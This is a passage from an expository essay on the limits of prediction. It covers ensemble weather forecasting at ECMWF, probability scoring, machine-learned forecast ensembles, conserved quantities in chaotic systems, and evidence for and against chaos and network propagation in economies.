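Nobody in this dispute denies sensitive dependence. Vonich and Hakim themselves ran GraphCast from nearly identical states, and after the first few days the differences between the forecasts doubled about once a day. In Selz and Craig's experiments, every model, physics-based or not, showed similar growth from the second day onwards.

The models differ in how strongly errors in small motions affect large ones, which determines how much longer forecasts could become with better measurements. If errors doubled every day, however small they were, each thousandfold improvement in the starting data would extend forecasts by another ten days. If ICON represents error growth correctly, better data can't extend forecasts beyond about two weeks.

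Even without a finite limit, next season's weather would depend on tiny details of today's. If errors doubled every day, an error a billion times smaller than the initial errors in today's forecasts would grow to that size in a month.

The physics-based evidence for a limit looks stronger at present, because the main evidence against it is Vonich and Hakim's result, and they now doubt what it means. A useful test would be to run their fitted starting states in a physics-based model that simulates thunderclouds. If that model also followed the actual weather well past two weeks, overfitting to GraphCast would be an unlikely explanation. A failure would be less informative, since starting states fitted to GraphCast may not suit another model.

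## Ensemble forecasts and what stays predictable

The two-week limit is an average. Some forecasts are still good after ten days and others are badly wrong by the next morning, because how fast small errors grow depends on the weather at the time. Forecasters can gauge this growth by running the model many times from slightly different starting states. The runs together are called an *ensemble*, and each one is a *member*. Forecasters can place some trust in the forecast when the members stay close together. If the members scatter, the share that produce a storm is an estimate of how likely the storm is.

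### How ensembles replaced the single forecast

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed forecasting probabilities directly. The Liouville equation describes exactly how a probability distribution over starting states changes as each state follows the laws of motion. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, explains that solving it for the atmosphere was impossible in practice because the problem has effectively infinite dimensions. In 1974 Cecil Leith studied a substitute that needs less computation, the Monte Carlo forecast, which runs an ordinary weather model from a limited number of sampled starting states.

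The British Met Office began making monthly forecasts this way in November 1985. It ran its model seven times, from starting states 12 hours apart, and grouped the results into a few likely weather patterns. Palmer, who led the work, believes this was the first real-time ensemble forecast from a numerical model. Many meteorologists resisted using ensembles for forecasts of a few days because they thought anything inside the two-week limit was predictable, so the computing time should go into a better single forecast.

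In October 1987, forecasters failed to warn southern England of its worst storm in centuries, even hours before it struck. Palmer points out that predicting the size of the forecast's error, as some researchers wanted to do, would have been little help. People told only that a mild forecast might be far off would have had no reason to expect hurricane-force gusts, but a few stormy members in an ensemble would have given them one.

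The American weather service and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) started regular ensemble forecasts at the end of 1992. *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (Buizza and Richardson, 2017) reports that the European ensemble at first had 33 members on a 320-kilometre grid and ran only three days a week. The ensemble has had 51 members since 1996, and its grid spacing is now about 9 kilometres.

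### Choosing the starting states

Weather services estimate the current state of the atmosphere by *data assimilation*, which corrects a recent short forecast with new observations. Many slightly different states fit the observations about equally well, and an ensemble should start from a sample of them. In the 1980s, ECMWF tried to create such a sample by adding random noise to the best estimate, but the model smoothed most of the noise away and the ensemble members stayed too similar to be useful.

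ECMWF solved this by looking for *singular vectors*, the patterns of error that grow most over a fixed period, now two days. Such a pattern can grow even when it consists of parts that shrink. Suppose two almost identical patterns of error have strengths of 10 and −10, so they nearly cancel and leave a total error of about 1. If one shrinks by 10% in a day and the other by half, their strengths the next day are 9 and −5, which cancel less and leave a total error of about 4. If the matrix *A* describes how small differences change over two days, the singular vectors are the eigenvectors of *A*ᵀ*A*. Computing them requires an adjoint model, which ECMWF already had for data assimilation.

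The American service used *bred vectors* instead. It ran the model with and without a small random change, then repeatedly shrank the resulting difference back to its original size as the runs continued. This produces a pattern that has recently been growing, unlike a singular vector, which is about to grow. Palmer objects that breeding shrinks the whole difference by the same factor. Real observations correct the large-scale errors but leave the smallest ones almost untouched.

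In an *ensemble of data assimilations*, forecasters repeat the assimilation many times, each time altering the observations by random amounts about as large as their usual errors. The resulting starting states differ most where observations are few or poor. ECMWF combines these differences with singular vectors.

Forecast errors come from the model as well as from the starting state. ECMWF's early ensembles had too little spread by day 7 in the middle latitudes and by day 3 in the tropics. Larger initial differences would have corrected the spread at day 7 but made it too large on the first days. The ensembles left out uncertainty about the model itself, which has to estimate the effects of clouds and turbulence too small for its grid. From 1998, ECMWF multiplied these estimates by random factors during the run. Palmer reports that a refined version extended useful probability forecasts in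 the tropics by about four days. ECMWF has since adopted a different scheme, which it revised in its May 2026 upgrade because the forecasts of near-surface winds were spreading too widely.

### From 50 members to a storm probability

Suppose a harbour master has to decide on Monday whether to clear the harbour before Saturday. The forecast has 50 members, and in 12 of them Saturday's gusts exceed 90 kilometres an hour. The estimated probability of a storm is

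$$\frac{12}{50} = 24\%.$$

Clearing the harbour costs £20,000 and would prevent £100,000 of storm damage, so it is worth doing if the probability of a storm exceeds 20,000/100,000, or 20%. The harbour master should clear it because 12 of the 50 members, or 24%, show a storm, although most do not. The average of the members would be a poor guide here. If the 12 stormy members have gusts of 100 kilometres an hour and the other 38 have gusts of 40, the average is 54, which indicates a breezy day that no member predicts.

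Fifty members still give only a rough estimate. With a true probability of 24%, the number of stormy members would typically vary by about 3 (√(50 × 0.24 × 0.76)), or 6 percentage points, so this ensemble can't distinguish 24% from the break-even 20%. With ten members, the uncertainty would be about 14 points. Buizza and Richardson report clear improvements from increasing an ensemble from 10 to 50 members and smaller ones beyond that, except for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 members will show it.

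### Checking the probabilities

A single probability forecast can hardly be proved wrong, since a 24% chance of a storm on Saturday is compatible with both a storm and a calm day. So forecasters check many forecasts together. An ensemble is *reliable* if events to which it gives a probability of 24% happen about 24% of the time. Reliability alone is not enough, because anyone can achieve it by quoting how often storms occurred on the same date in past years. Meteorologists call that distribution of past weather *climatology*. A good ensemble gives probabilities as close to 0 or 100% as possible while staying reliable.

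Another check compares the spread of the members with the error of their average. If the ensemble is perfect, the real weather is like one more member, so it should lie about as far from the average as the members do. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, a 2026 paper on machine-learned forecasts, gives the usual spread–skill ratio for *M* members:

$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}} \times \frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error of the average}}.$$

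The square root corrects for the finite number of members and makes a difference of only 1% when *M* is 50. A ratio below 1 means that the members are too similar and the forecasts are overconfident.

In 2016 the spread of ECMWF's ensemble matched its error very well, while the British and American ensembles, which didn't use singular vectors, had too little spread. ECMWF's ensemble would also have had too little spread without singular vectors. Palmer notes that the comparison between centres doesn't prove that singular vectors caused the difference. The good match is also partly by design, because ECMWF added and adjusted its sources of spread with this test in mind.

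To compare ensembles, researchers mostly use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *x*, and *y* is the temperature that occurs, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left[F(x) - \mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\right]^2 dx,$$

where **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For a single forecast this is just the size of the error, so a forecast of 22 degrees on a day that reaches 24 scores 2. An ensemble with half its members at 20 degrees and half at 24 scores only 1, because *F* is off by a half over a range of four degrees.

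### Machine-learned ensembles

The first machine-learned weather models produced poor ensembles because they were trained to minimise squared error, which favours a blurred average when several outcomes are possible. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes how ECMWF's network avoids this. The network receives random noise inside its calculations, so each run gives a different forecast. During training it makes two forecasts at a time, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards it for making them differ by the right amount. Fifty of the ensemble's members also start from the same altered states as the physics-based ensemble.

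ECMWF put AIFS ENS into regular use alongside its physics-based ensemble in July 2025 and replaced the first version with a second in May 2026. The first version improved scores by up to 25% for weather well above the ground. When checked against weather station measurements, it was better for temperature at every range up to 15 days and for rain during the first half of the forecast, but worse for wind. Its spread was somewhat too large. Lang and Magnusson suspect this is because ECMWF sized the initial differences for the physics-based model, which makes larger errors.

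Several ensembles published since then score better than the physics-based one. A model in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (2026) beat it on all 600 combinations of variable and forecast range and had a spread–skill ratio of 1.00 at 15 days. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports an average improvement of 8.3%. A small version of that model, which took little more than a day to train on one graphics processor, improved on the physics-based ensemble by 2.8%. Google DeepMind's FGN scores 6.3% better than the full-sized Sonny-ENS.

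These gains extend the forecast by less time than they may seem to. *U-Cast* (2026) gives the following scores, converted here to metres, for the height of a mid-level pressure surface.

| Forecast range | Physics-based ensemble | GenCast (machine-learned) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.3 m | 2.1 m | 10% |
| 3 days | 5.9 m | 5.5 m | 7% |
| 10 days | 26.7 m | 25.9 m | 3% |

Between days 3 and 10 the error grows by about 24% a day on average, so a 3% improvement at day 10 is worth three or four hours of lead time, or somewhat more if growth has slowed by then. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) made ensembles by randomly altering the weights of trained networks. At day 10 these ensembles were clearly better than climatology but worse than AIFS ENS. By day 15 their advantage over climatology had shrunk towards zero, and one ensemble was slightly worse.

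### How long forecasts keep some skill

In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) measured how far ahead ECMWF's ensemble was better than climatology. They used a year of 32-day forecasts from 2012 and 2013, corrected the model's known biases, and found when the ensemble's error score (CRPS) stopped being significantly lower than climatology's. For weather at a given place and moment, this happened after 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and region. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) gives these figures for the temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 kilometres.

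| What the forecast describes | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere | Tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-minute average, details down to 170 km | 23 days | 16.5 days | 22 days |
| 2-day average, details down to 170 km | 25 days | 18 days | 26 days |
| 8-day average, details down to 170 km | over 28 days | 25 days | over 28 days |
| 40-minute average, features of 3,000 km or more | over 32 days | 23 days | 26.5 days |

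These figures don't refute the two-week limit. Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that skill near the end of these periods is very small and useful to few people. Under the criterion, any detectable advantage over climatology counts as skill, whereas the older estimates were for forecasts of actual weather patterns. The ensemble also includes an ocean model, so some of its late skill may come from sea temperatures.

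Part of the extra time comes from using probabilities. Suppose the weather on a given date varies from year to year with variance σ². A single forecast that has lost all connection with the real weather has a mean squared error of 2σ², because the forecast and the weather vary independently, each with variance σ². Always predicting the average for that date, known as climatology, has an error of only σ². A single forecast therefore becomes worse than climatology while it still contains some information. An ensemble can still use that information by shifting its probabilities slightly.

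Averages stay predictable longer than details because averaging reduces the fast fluctuations. Suppose a warm sea will raise next month's temperature in a coastal town by 1 degree, while the weather moves individual days up and down by about 4 degrees. On any one day, the 1 degree is hard to notice. If the weather changes every four days or so, a 28-day month contains about seven independent spells, and their average fluctuates by only 4/√7, or about 1.5 degrees. The effect of the sea is unchanged, but the noise is less than half as large. When the cause changes slowly, averages can be predictable much further ahead. ECMWF's seasonal forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, which govern El Niño, keep some skill for up to a year.

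ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (4 December 2026) explains that weeks 2 to 6 are hard to forecast because most of the information in the starting state is gone after about two weeks, while the influence of the ocean and the land is still weak. It introduces an experimental machine-learned ensemble for this range that matches the physics-based one. Seventeen days in advance, 45 members of the new ensemble predicted a sudden warming of the stratosphere on 10 November.

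### What the spread does not show

An ensemble can only partly show whether a distant outcome depends on ever more of the present. Its members start close together and end up with unrelated weather, so differences too small for observations to rule out change the outcome. The spread among the members measures how far present uncertainty grows, but not which parts of the present are responsible.

Forecasters can try to identify the starting values that influence a storm by checking which ones correlate with a stormy outcome across the ensemble members, but 50 members are far too few to test millions of starting values. Among a million independent values with no influence on the storm, about 200 would have a correlation of 0.5 or stronger with it by chance. Restricting the search to places that could plausibly affect the storm helps, and adjoint models avoid the problem when the differences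 in starting values are small.

An outcome can depend a lot on the present even when the ensemble's spread is small. Tomorrow's temperature depends heavily on the height of the sun, which is the same in every member and so adds nothing to the spread. After about three weeks, the members differ from each other about as much as the weather on the same date differs from year to year. The spread then stops growing, even if later outcomes depend on more places or finer details.

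### Weather and climate

Forecasters can't predict the exact weather in Chicago on a particular day next July, but they can predict that it will probably be warmer than in January. That is a forecast of statistics under changed conditions, in this case a higher sun, rather than of a particular state, and it requires no knowledge of today's weather.

In Poincaré's gambling game, too, the long-run share of each colour is predictable even though the next colour is not. Anyone could work out, without watching a spin, that repainting ten of the fifty black sections red would raise the share of red from 50% to 60%. Climate projections likewise predict how the statistics of weather change when the air contains more carbon dioxide, so a wrong weather forecast for next Tuesday is no evidence against them.

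Model errors can also make statistics hard to predict. Palmer reports that many forecasts of average seasonal rainfall are far from reliable, apparently because of errors in the models, and advises caution about projections of regional rainfall in a changed climate. Averaging many runs doesn't remove a wrong estimate of how clouds respond to warming, because every run contains it.

### What survives on a billiard table

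Some quantities remain predictable even when the details of a system have become hopeless. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, explains this with an idealised billiard table on which the balls roll without friction and lose no energy when they collide. A player shoots a ball along a line of balls that are a distance *L* apart and have radius *R*. The aim is off by a small angle Δθ, so the ball arrives at the next one *L*Δθ too far to one side. This tilts the line between their centres by about *L*Δθ/2*R*, and the second ball sets off along that line. Each collision therefore multiplies the error:

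$$\Delta\theta_n \approx \left(\frac{L}{2R}\right)^n \Delta\theta_0.$$

With balls 5.7 centimetres across and 57 centimetres apart, each collision multiplies an error in direction by 10. An error of a thousandth of a degree becomes 10 degrees after four collisions, so the ball struck in the fourth collision misses the next one.

The total energy doesn't change, because collisions only pass it from one ball to another. A player who knows it to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% after a million collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. After enough collisions, these quantities are all the player can predict about the state of the table from what they knew at the start.

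A gas works much like this, with volume in place of the table's area. Forecasting where the atoms in a tank of argon will be even a nanosecond from now is hard. But for *N* atoms with total energy *E* in a volume *V*, the pressure and temperature are

$$p = \frac{2E}{3V}, \qquad T = \frac{2E}{3Nk},$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A forecaster who knows these three numbers can predict the pressure in a sealed, insulated tank next year.

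The motion of the balls is reversible, so no information disappears. The player starts out knowing the first few digits of each position and none of the later ones. Collisions mix the two, until the player knows a lot about how the early and late digits are related but almost nothing about the early digits alone. Similarly, learning only that two hidden coin tosses match gives information about the pair but doesn't help with guessing either coin.

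Wentworth expects that for most systems, a fairly short summary contains everything that matters far into the future. The length of that summary has to be worked out for each system. The real atmosphere gains energy from the Sun and loses it to space, so its energy isn't fixed, and forecasters rely instead on things that change slowly, such as the heat in the upper ocean. For the inner planets, a few combinations of the orbits' properties serve the same purpose.

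### More dependence, less predictive relevance

A longer horizon therefore has two opposite effects. The outcome comes to depend counterfactually on more details, while nearly all of those details become less useful for predicting it. A game with coins shows how both can happen at once. Suppose the outcome is whether the number of heads is even or odd. Turning over any coin changes it, so it depends on every coin. Suppose also that a forecaster sees all the coins but misreads each with a probability of 10%. With *n* coins, the forecaster gets the outcome right with probability

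$$\frac{1 + 0.8^n}{2}.$$

If a longer horizon brings more coins into play, the results are as follows.

| Coins that could change the outcome | Chance of a correct forecast | Gain from reading one coin perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 points |
| 5 | 66% | 4 points |
| 10 | 55% | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.1 points |

Each coin is still as decisive as when there was only one, but reading it barely helps the forecaster because of the errors in reading all the others. Someone who already knew nineteen of the coins for certain could learn the outcome from the last one, but no weather forecaster is ever in that position.

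The coins exaggerate the effect, since large patterns in the atmosphere stay informative for longer than small ones, but the same thing eventually happens there. Buizza and Leutbecher cite a 2008 study in which Richard Kleeman ran ensembles of 1,000 to 10,000 members with a coarse model and fixed sea temperatures. After about 45 days in the middle latitudes, the distribution of the members matched climatology. By then, knowing the starting state no longer helped to predict the weather, even though almost any change to that state would have led to different weather.

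### Details that do not fade

Some exceptions are very small details. A will written in 1960 may leave a house to one sister or the other, depending on a single word. Sixty years later, the weather on the day of signing no longer helps to predict anything, but that word still determines who owns the house, and anyone who had read the will could have predicted the owner.

The word lasts because readers treat many slightly different shapes as the same letter. A smudge or a shaky hand makes no difference unless it turns one letter into another, and each new copy starts with clean letters. Small errors therefore disappear instead of growing or piling up. Computer memory works the same way, treating a range of voltages as the same bit value.

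Records can also preserve an unpredictable outcome. In a lottery machine, the tumbling balls amplify differences that nobody could measure, so the numbers can't be forecast. Once an official has written them down, they determine who has the money for decades. From then on, a forecaster can use the written record and doesn't need the microscopic details that decided the draw.

Genes are the main natural example. When people have children, only about one letter of DNA in a hundred million changes, so a single-letter difference can persist for thousands of years and still affect who gets a disease. Poincaré's example of Napoleon's conception combines this with chaos, because tiny differences decided which sperm cell arrived first, and the genes were then fixed for life. Faithful copying doesn't make a gene's future predictable, because each child inherits only one of a parent's two copies, and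 who has children depends on many accidents.

Wentworth's summary can include genes and documents, but then it is no longer short. Three numbers are enough to summarize a tank of argon, while one person's DNA has two sets of about three billion letters each.

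## Whether economies amplify small differences

Economic forecasts, like weather forecasts, get worse the further ahead they reach, but this alone doesn't show that economies amplify small differences. Forecasts can go wrong because small errors about the present grow, or because new shocks keep arriving, such as wars, inventions and bad harvests, which no description of today's economy includes.

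A random walk shows the effect of new shocks alone. Suppose a country's output grows by 3% a year on average, and each year's growth differs from this average by a random amount, typically 2.5 percentage points. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives roughly these figures for the United States since 1950. The differences partly cancel, so a forecast of output *h* years ahead is typically off by about 2.5% × √*h*. The table compares this error with a small mistake about today's output that doubles every year.

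| Years ahead | Error from new shocks | Error from a 0.1% mistake that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 7.5% | 51% |

In the random walk, two economies that start 0.1% apart and go through the same shocks are still 0.1% apart after nine years, so perfect statistics about the present would hardly improve the forecast. If errors doubled every year instead, halving the initial error would keep the forecast useful for one more year.

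Small shocks can also have large effects without any growth of present differences. In Bouchaud's simplest example, shocks η of strength σ keep pushing a quantity *x* away from its equilibrium, and it returns at a rate κ:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\kappa x + \eta.$$

If κ is the rate of recovery and σ the size of the shocks, the variance of *x* is σ²/(2κ) and a disturbance lasts about 1/κ. Cutting κ to a tenth makes the variance and the duration ten times as large, so an economy that recovers slowly can turn modest shocks into deep, long slumps. But the gap between two copies that receive the same shocks shrinks as e^(−κt). The Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate of small differences, is therefore −κ, which is negative however deep the slumps are.

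### Looking for chaos in economic data

Economists began looking for chaos in their data in the 1980s. William Barnett and Ping Chen reported finding it in measures of the money supply. Two other economists confirmed the result with the same data. A third group disputed it and nearly every other published finding of chaos in economic data.

One of the standard tools was the Brock-Dechert-Scheinkman (BDS) test, which looks for hidden order by counting near-repeats. In a long series generated by the doubling map, two values taken from distant parts of the series lie within 0.1 of each other 19% of the time. If successive values were independent, like rolls of a die, the values that follow them would also be that close in 19% of these cases, so both pairs would be close 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6% of the time. In the doubling map, both pairs are close 9.5% of the time, because half of all close pairs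 have close successors. The BDS test checks whether such a discrepancy is too large to be due to chance.

A large discrepancy between the number of near-repeats observed and the number expected by chance shows only that successive values are not independent. Near-repeats also occur when each value tends to stay close to the one before it, so economists first remove whatever a linear formula (a weighted sum of past values) can predict, then test the remainder. Any order they still find may be chaos or something else, such as the alternation of calm and turbulent periods in a stock market.

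In *A Single-Blind Controlled Competition Among Tests for Nonlinearity and Chaos* (1997), Barnett, Gallant and colleagues tried five tests on artificial data to find out why the published results disagreed. They used five formulas, of which one was chaotic, one was linear with random noise, and three were random and nonlinear but not chaotic. Each formula generated one series of 380 values and another of 2,000. Specialists in four of the tests received the ten series without being told where they came from, and the organisers ran the fifth, the BDS test, with standard software.

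| Test | What it looks for | 380 values | 2,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinich | one type of nonlinearity | 3 right, 2 wrong | 3 right, 1 wrong, 1 unclear |
| BDS | any nonlinearity | 2 right, 3 unclear | 5 right |
| White | nonlinearity in the average | 4 right, 1 wrong | 4 right, 1 wrong |
| Kaplan | any nonlinearity | 5 right | 5 right |
| Nychka and others | chaos | 5 right | 5 right |

Chaos requires nonlinearity, but most nonlinear systems are not chaotic, so only the last test checks for chaos directly. It trains a small neural network to predict the next value from the previous few, then calculates how fast small differences would grow under the network's rule. This growth rate is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value counts as chaos.

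Despite the perfect score, the contest left open whether the test can find chaos underneath noise, which every real economic series contains, because the only chaotic series was also the only one without noise. The series were also long by economists' standards. Collecting 380 quarterly figures would take 95 years and collecting 2,000 would take 500, while official quarterly figures for American output go back only to 1947.

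Barnett and colleagues add that none of the tests can locate the source of any chaos they find. Chaotic weather that affects harvests could make prices look chaotic even if the economy only passed the disturbance on.

Shintani and Linton (2003), in *Is There Chaos in the World Economy?*, also estimated Lyapunov exponents with neural networks, and calculated the uncertainty of the estimates. They rejected a positive exponent in many cases for the output of various countries, and write that this may mean outside shocks explain business cycles better than chaos does. In *Nonparametric Neural Network Estimation of Lyapunov Exponents* (2003), they applied the method to daily stock returns, which provide much longer series, and rejected chaos at the 1% level in most cases.

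These results are evidence against simple chaos, which involves only a handful of variables. They are much weaker evidence against chaos with hundreds of variables, because a network that receives only a few past values would treat most of the movement as noise. A larger network could not learn the rule from the available data either. If the range of each variable is divided into ten parts, five variables have 100,000 possible combinations, but the American record contains only about 320 quarters. Lorenz had the same problem when he searched weather records for pairs of similar days and found no very close ones.

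A more recent approach is to derive equations from the data and study those. *Topological characterisation of a chaotic attractor with an additional branch* (2025) derives a model from French data, focusing on inflation and unemployment, and analyses the model's chaotic behaviour. This is weak evidence that the French economy is itself chaotic, because equations with quite different long-run behaviour can fit a short series about equally well.

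### Models that do produce chaos

It is easier to find chaos in models of economic behaviour. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who repeatedly play a game with 50 possible moves each and randomly chosen payoffs. Each player keeps a score *Q* for every move and updates it according to how well the move does against the opponent's current mix of moves:

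$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \sum_j \Pi_{ij}\,y_j(t).$$

Here Πᵢⱼ is the payoff from move *i* against move *j*, *y*ⱼ is how often the opponent plays *j*, and α is the rate at which the player forgets. The player chooses move *i* with probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ), so a player with a large β strongly prefers whatever has worked best.

The players usually settled on fixed strategies when one's gain was the other's loss and memories were short, but their strategies often cycled or changed chaotically when the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In one chaotic case, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long stretches and then suddenly become one of the most likely. The players' total winnings alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets.

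An opponent may still be predictable when play is chaotic. If the strategies follow a chaotic pattern with only a few dimensions, a careful observer can look for similar moments in the past and see what came next. Galla and Farmer often found patterns with so many dimensions that no realistic amount of data would contain a close match. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos in much smaller games, with only two moves per player, though that chaos had few dimensions. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) found complex behaviour to be "ubiquitous" in games with many players.

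All this assumes that people learn roughly as the formula describes. Galla and Farmer point out that the forgetting rates and preferences measured in laboratory games are near or inside the chaotic range. But most of those experiments involved few moves, and people who notice a pattern may stop following the rule. The 2017 paper also raises the question of whether such learning rules represent real players.

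The rule that software follows is less of a guess, because somebody wrote it. Many advertisers now leave their bidding in online auctions to programs that buy as much value as they can while earning a required return on each dollar spent. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that a simple version of this bidding can be chaotic. Earlier researchers had found only patterns that almost repeat.

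Their main construction makes the bids behave like Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaos, and they computed a positive Lyapunov exponent for it. The construction requires a carefully designed set of items and minimum prices. A much simpler auction, with two bidders and two items, is chaotic only if the programs adjust their bids in large enough steps. So chaos is possible in such markets, but the proof doesn't show how often it happens in the auctions that advertisers use.

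Chaos also appears in New Keynesian models, which central banks use widely and in which prices adjust slowly. Barnett, Bella and colleagues (2020), in *Shilnikov Chaos, Low Interest Rates, and New Keynesian Macroeconomics*, found it in a model where the central bank responds strongly to inflation, a policy economists usually expect to stabilize an economy. The model looks well behaved near its equilibrium, and the chaos appears only further away. In the same team's *Chaos in the UK New Keynesian Macroeconomy*, the standard version is chaotic only within a restricted range of settings, and the chaos disappears if the central bank responds weakly to inflation while inflation is high.

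*Agent-based models* simulate firms and households that follow simple rules, without assuming that markets are always in equilibrium. Bouchaud reviews models of firm networks in which prices and production never settle and can fluctuate chaotically without any outside shock. He argues that equilibrium is probably the exception in large economies, and that the burden of proof should lie with those who assume it. But he writes that there is "no smoking gun", since none of these models has yet made a precise prediction that the data clearly confirm.

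Bouchaud's argument also covers instabilities that are not chaotic. One of his examples is a restaurant that people like better when it is full. Someone goes if their willingness to pay exceeds *p* − *J*φ, where *p* is the price, φ is the share of seats taken and *J* measures the appeal of a crowd. Suppose willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *p* is 1.5, *J* is 2, and people expect the same attendance as the previous evening. If the restaurant starts 51% full, attendance on the following evenings is 52, 54, 58, 66, 82 and 100%. If it starts 49% full, attendance is 48, 46, 42, 34, 18 and 0%.

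When two restaurants are each about half full, a small difference between them doubles every evening, as in a chaotic system. But restaurants that start 60% and 61% full both end up full, and once a restaurant is full or empty, small differences disappear. The outcome depends on small details only when a restaurant starts close to half full, and looking further ahead doesn't make it depend on ever smaller details.

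*Endogenous business cycles via state-dependent saving and noise-induced metastability* (2026) describes an economy in which saving varies with the state of the economy. This creates two stable conditions, and random shocks to saving move the economy between them at irregular intervals, resembling booms and recessions. In such an economy, the date of a distant recession depends mainly on shocks that haven't happened yet.

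### How a disturbance spreads through suppliers

An outcome can depend on a large part of the economy without any chaos, because firms buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief described this with a matrix *A*, in which each entry gives the value of one firm's product that another firm needs for each pound of its own output. The firms' outputs *x* have to cover both these supplies, *Ax*, and what final customers buy, *d*. Solving *x* = *Ax* + *d* gives

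$$x = (I-A)^{-1}d = (I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots)\,d.$$

The term *Ad* is what the suppliers produce, *A*²*d* is what their suppliers produce, and so on. Suppose every firm spends half its revenue on supplies, divided equally among five suppliers, and no two firms share a supplier. If a bakery sells an extra £100 of bread, the extra sales are as follows.

| Tier | Number of firms | Extra sales per firm | Total for the tier |
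|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 1 | £100 | £100 |
| Suppliers | 5 | £10 | £50 |
| Their suppliers | 25 | £1 | £25 |
| Third tier | 125 | 10p | £12.50 |
| Fourth tier | 625 | 1p | £6.25 |
| Eighth tier | 390,625 | 0.0001p | 39p |

Each tier has five times as many firms as the one before, and each firm matters a tenth as much. The totals add up to £200, however many tiers there are, because firms spend less on supplies than they earn. The same weights apply to costs. If one firm in the third tier raises its prices by 10% and everyone passes the increase on, the bakery's costs rise by 0.01% of its revenue. The bakery therefore depends on hundreds of thousands of firms, but only very slightly on nearly all of them. In the weather, by contrast, a distant disturbance can eventually matter as much as a nearby one.

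An input's share of costs can understate the effect of a shortage, since a carmaker that lacks a cheap part may be unable to finish any cars. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) tested this with the earthquake and tsunami that hit north-eastern Japan in March 2011. They used credit-agency records that list the suppliers and customers of about 750,000 Japanese firms to compare firms at different distances from the disaster along the supply chain. They excluded all firms in the four worst-hit prefectures. The table gives the loss of sales growth in the following year, relative to similar firms five or more links away.

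| Links from a firm in the disaster area | Customers, customers' customers, etc. | Suppliers, suppliers' suppliers, etc. |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |

Power cuts after the Fukushima accident probably don't explain these firms' losses, because the pattern was similar in western Japan, where the grid runs at a different frequency from the east's and was largely unaffected. The pattern disappeared when Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real supply links with random ones, which suggests that the links themselves mattered. Among firms with only one plant, the losses one link away were smaller, at 2.3 points.

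The losses shrank with distance much more slowly than in the bakery example. Firms several links away may have had many separate connections to the disaster area, and they may have run short of things they couldn't replace. Very few Japanese firms were more than five commercial links from the damage, wherever they were located. In a chain of magnets or in the atmosphere, by contrast, a disturbance has to cross the space in between.

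The four prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output. Using a model of the network, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points, roughly double the 0.21 points it would have lost if the damaged firms had had no links with the rest of the country. Japan's industrial production fell by 13.4% in April 2011, but a year after the earthquake it was growing at its earlier rate.

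Although the total recovered, some firms may have permanently lost customers to competitors and never returned to their old paths.

### Why a few firms matter so much

Most firms are too small to affect a national economy on their own, and their good and bad years tend to cancel out. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) considers a million firms of equal size whose output varies independently by 12% a year. National output then varies by 12%/√1,000,000, or 0.012%, far less than the roughly 1% that economists observe.

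But firms are very unequal. The number of American firms above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, so there are about a tenth as many firms above ten times the size. A single firm with sales worth 2% of national output contributes a variation of 12% × 2% = 0.24%, twenty times as much as the million equal firms together. For unequal firms, Gabaix replaces 1/√*N* with

$$h = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\text{sales of firm } i}{\text{GDP}}\right)^2},$$

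which was 5.3% for the United States in 2008. The predicted variation is 12% × 5.3%, or about 0.63%, before any knock-on effects. When Gabaix measured how the 100 largest American firms deviated from their average growth, these deviations accounted for about a third of the variation in national growth. In Finland, Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points of growth in 2000.

Gabaix's estimate of a third is probably too high, because it assumes that large firms fluctuate as much in percentage terms as small ones. In *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?*, Yeh (2021) used confidential census data on all American employers and found that fluctuations fall steeply with size. Allowing for this, firm-specific shocks explain at most 15% of the variation.

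Even 15% is a lot for so few firms, and it makes the economy unlike the atmosphere. For the New York snowstorm of 2018, the many weakly sensitive places across North America together mattered more than the most sensitive area. Someone looking for firms that could noticeably change next year's national output can start with a published list of the largest. An accident at one of them matters because the firm is already large, so the effect doesn't require a small difference to grow.

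### Forecasts of growth and inflation

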